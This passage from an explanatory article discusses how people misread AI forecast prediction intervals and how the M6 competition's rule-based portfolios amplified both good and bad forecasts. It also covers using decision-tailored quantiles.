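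A more basic problem is that people can misread the intervals themselves. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners saw AI forecasts with prediction intervals drawn as bands. When asked which days were the most or least uncertain, they often chose the peak or trough of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. An investor making the same mistake would call a forecast of 6% to 8% more uncertain than one of −5% to 5%. A short explanation on the screen did not correct the mistake, and participants also struggled to act on the uncertainty. Earlier studies had found that people could read such charts without help, so the display and the audience probably matter. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (2024) notes that researchers use several names for these ranges, including "credible interval" and "uncertainty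 interval", and recommends standard terms.

Giving a human banker the final say did not reduce the quality of AI investment advice in a field experiment at a large European savings bank (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*). The experiment did not test intervals.

### Giving the forecast to a rule

After M6 ended, Makridakis and colleagues calculated how teams would have done if a rule had chosen their portfolios from their forecasts. For each asset, the rule reduces a team's five probabilities to an expected rank between 1 and 5. It then standardises this rank and multiplies it by the asset's forecast volatility and an assumed correlation of 0.1 between forecasts and outcomes to get an expected return. The low correlation keeps the expected returns small. The rule then uses a separate model of how the assets move together to pick the weights with the highest expected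 return for their risk, and aims for at least as much risk as the team took.

The table groups the submissions by how well their forecasts matched the returns that followed. The last two columns give the median ratio of annual return to risk.

| Correlation of forecasts with returns | Team's own portfolio | Rule's portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
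| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The rule increased both the gains from good forecasts and the losses from bad ones. The median annual return fell from −12.4% to −20.9% in the worst group and rose from 16.5% to 25.4% in the best. An investor can't know in advance which group a forecast will fall into. The simple average of the five ratios is 0.30 for the teams and 0.36 for the rule, so following the forecasts more strictly would have gained little overall.

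Results for the ten most accurate teams over the full year are more encouraging. The rule raised their average ratio from 0.23 to 0.87, but the median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50, so much of the average gain came from a few cases. For the ten best investors, the rule lowered the average from 2.05 to 0.65, so their success evidently did not come from their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that luck played a part.

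The rule uses only the expected rank, so this still does not test what probabilities add to a point forecast. The rule treats a stock with a 28% chance of landing in the top fifth and a 28% chance of landing in the bottom fifth the same as one with an equal chance of landing in each fifth, and it takes its estimate of risk from elsewhere.

An investment rule can also choose a portfolio without using forecasts. *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2025) reports a return of 9.5% on the competition data and a Sharpe ratio of 5.0 on the organisers' scale, against 0.45 for the benchmark. Values on that scale are about 15 times the usual annual Sharpe ratios, which are therefore roughly 0.34 and 0.03. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over one year is about 1, so chance could easily explain the difference.

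The M6 calculation and the production experiment suggest different risks for rules and for people. A person may misread the width of an interval or forget it when deciding. A rule applies the forecast the same way every time, even when the forecast is wrong, so its user has to decide beforehand how far to trust the model. The M6 rule sets that level of trust with an assumed correlation of 0.1, and the worst-case portfolios set it with a confidence bound on the expected return.

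Goodwin and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb, applied to 85% intervals, would have led to nearly optimal production decisions. A planner without such a rule may be better served by the result of the calculation than by its inputs. A forecaster who knows the costs can report the two-thirds quantile itself. The planner then gets a single number, as with a point forecast, but one chosen from the whole distribution to suit the decision.
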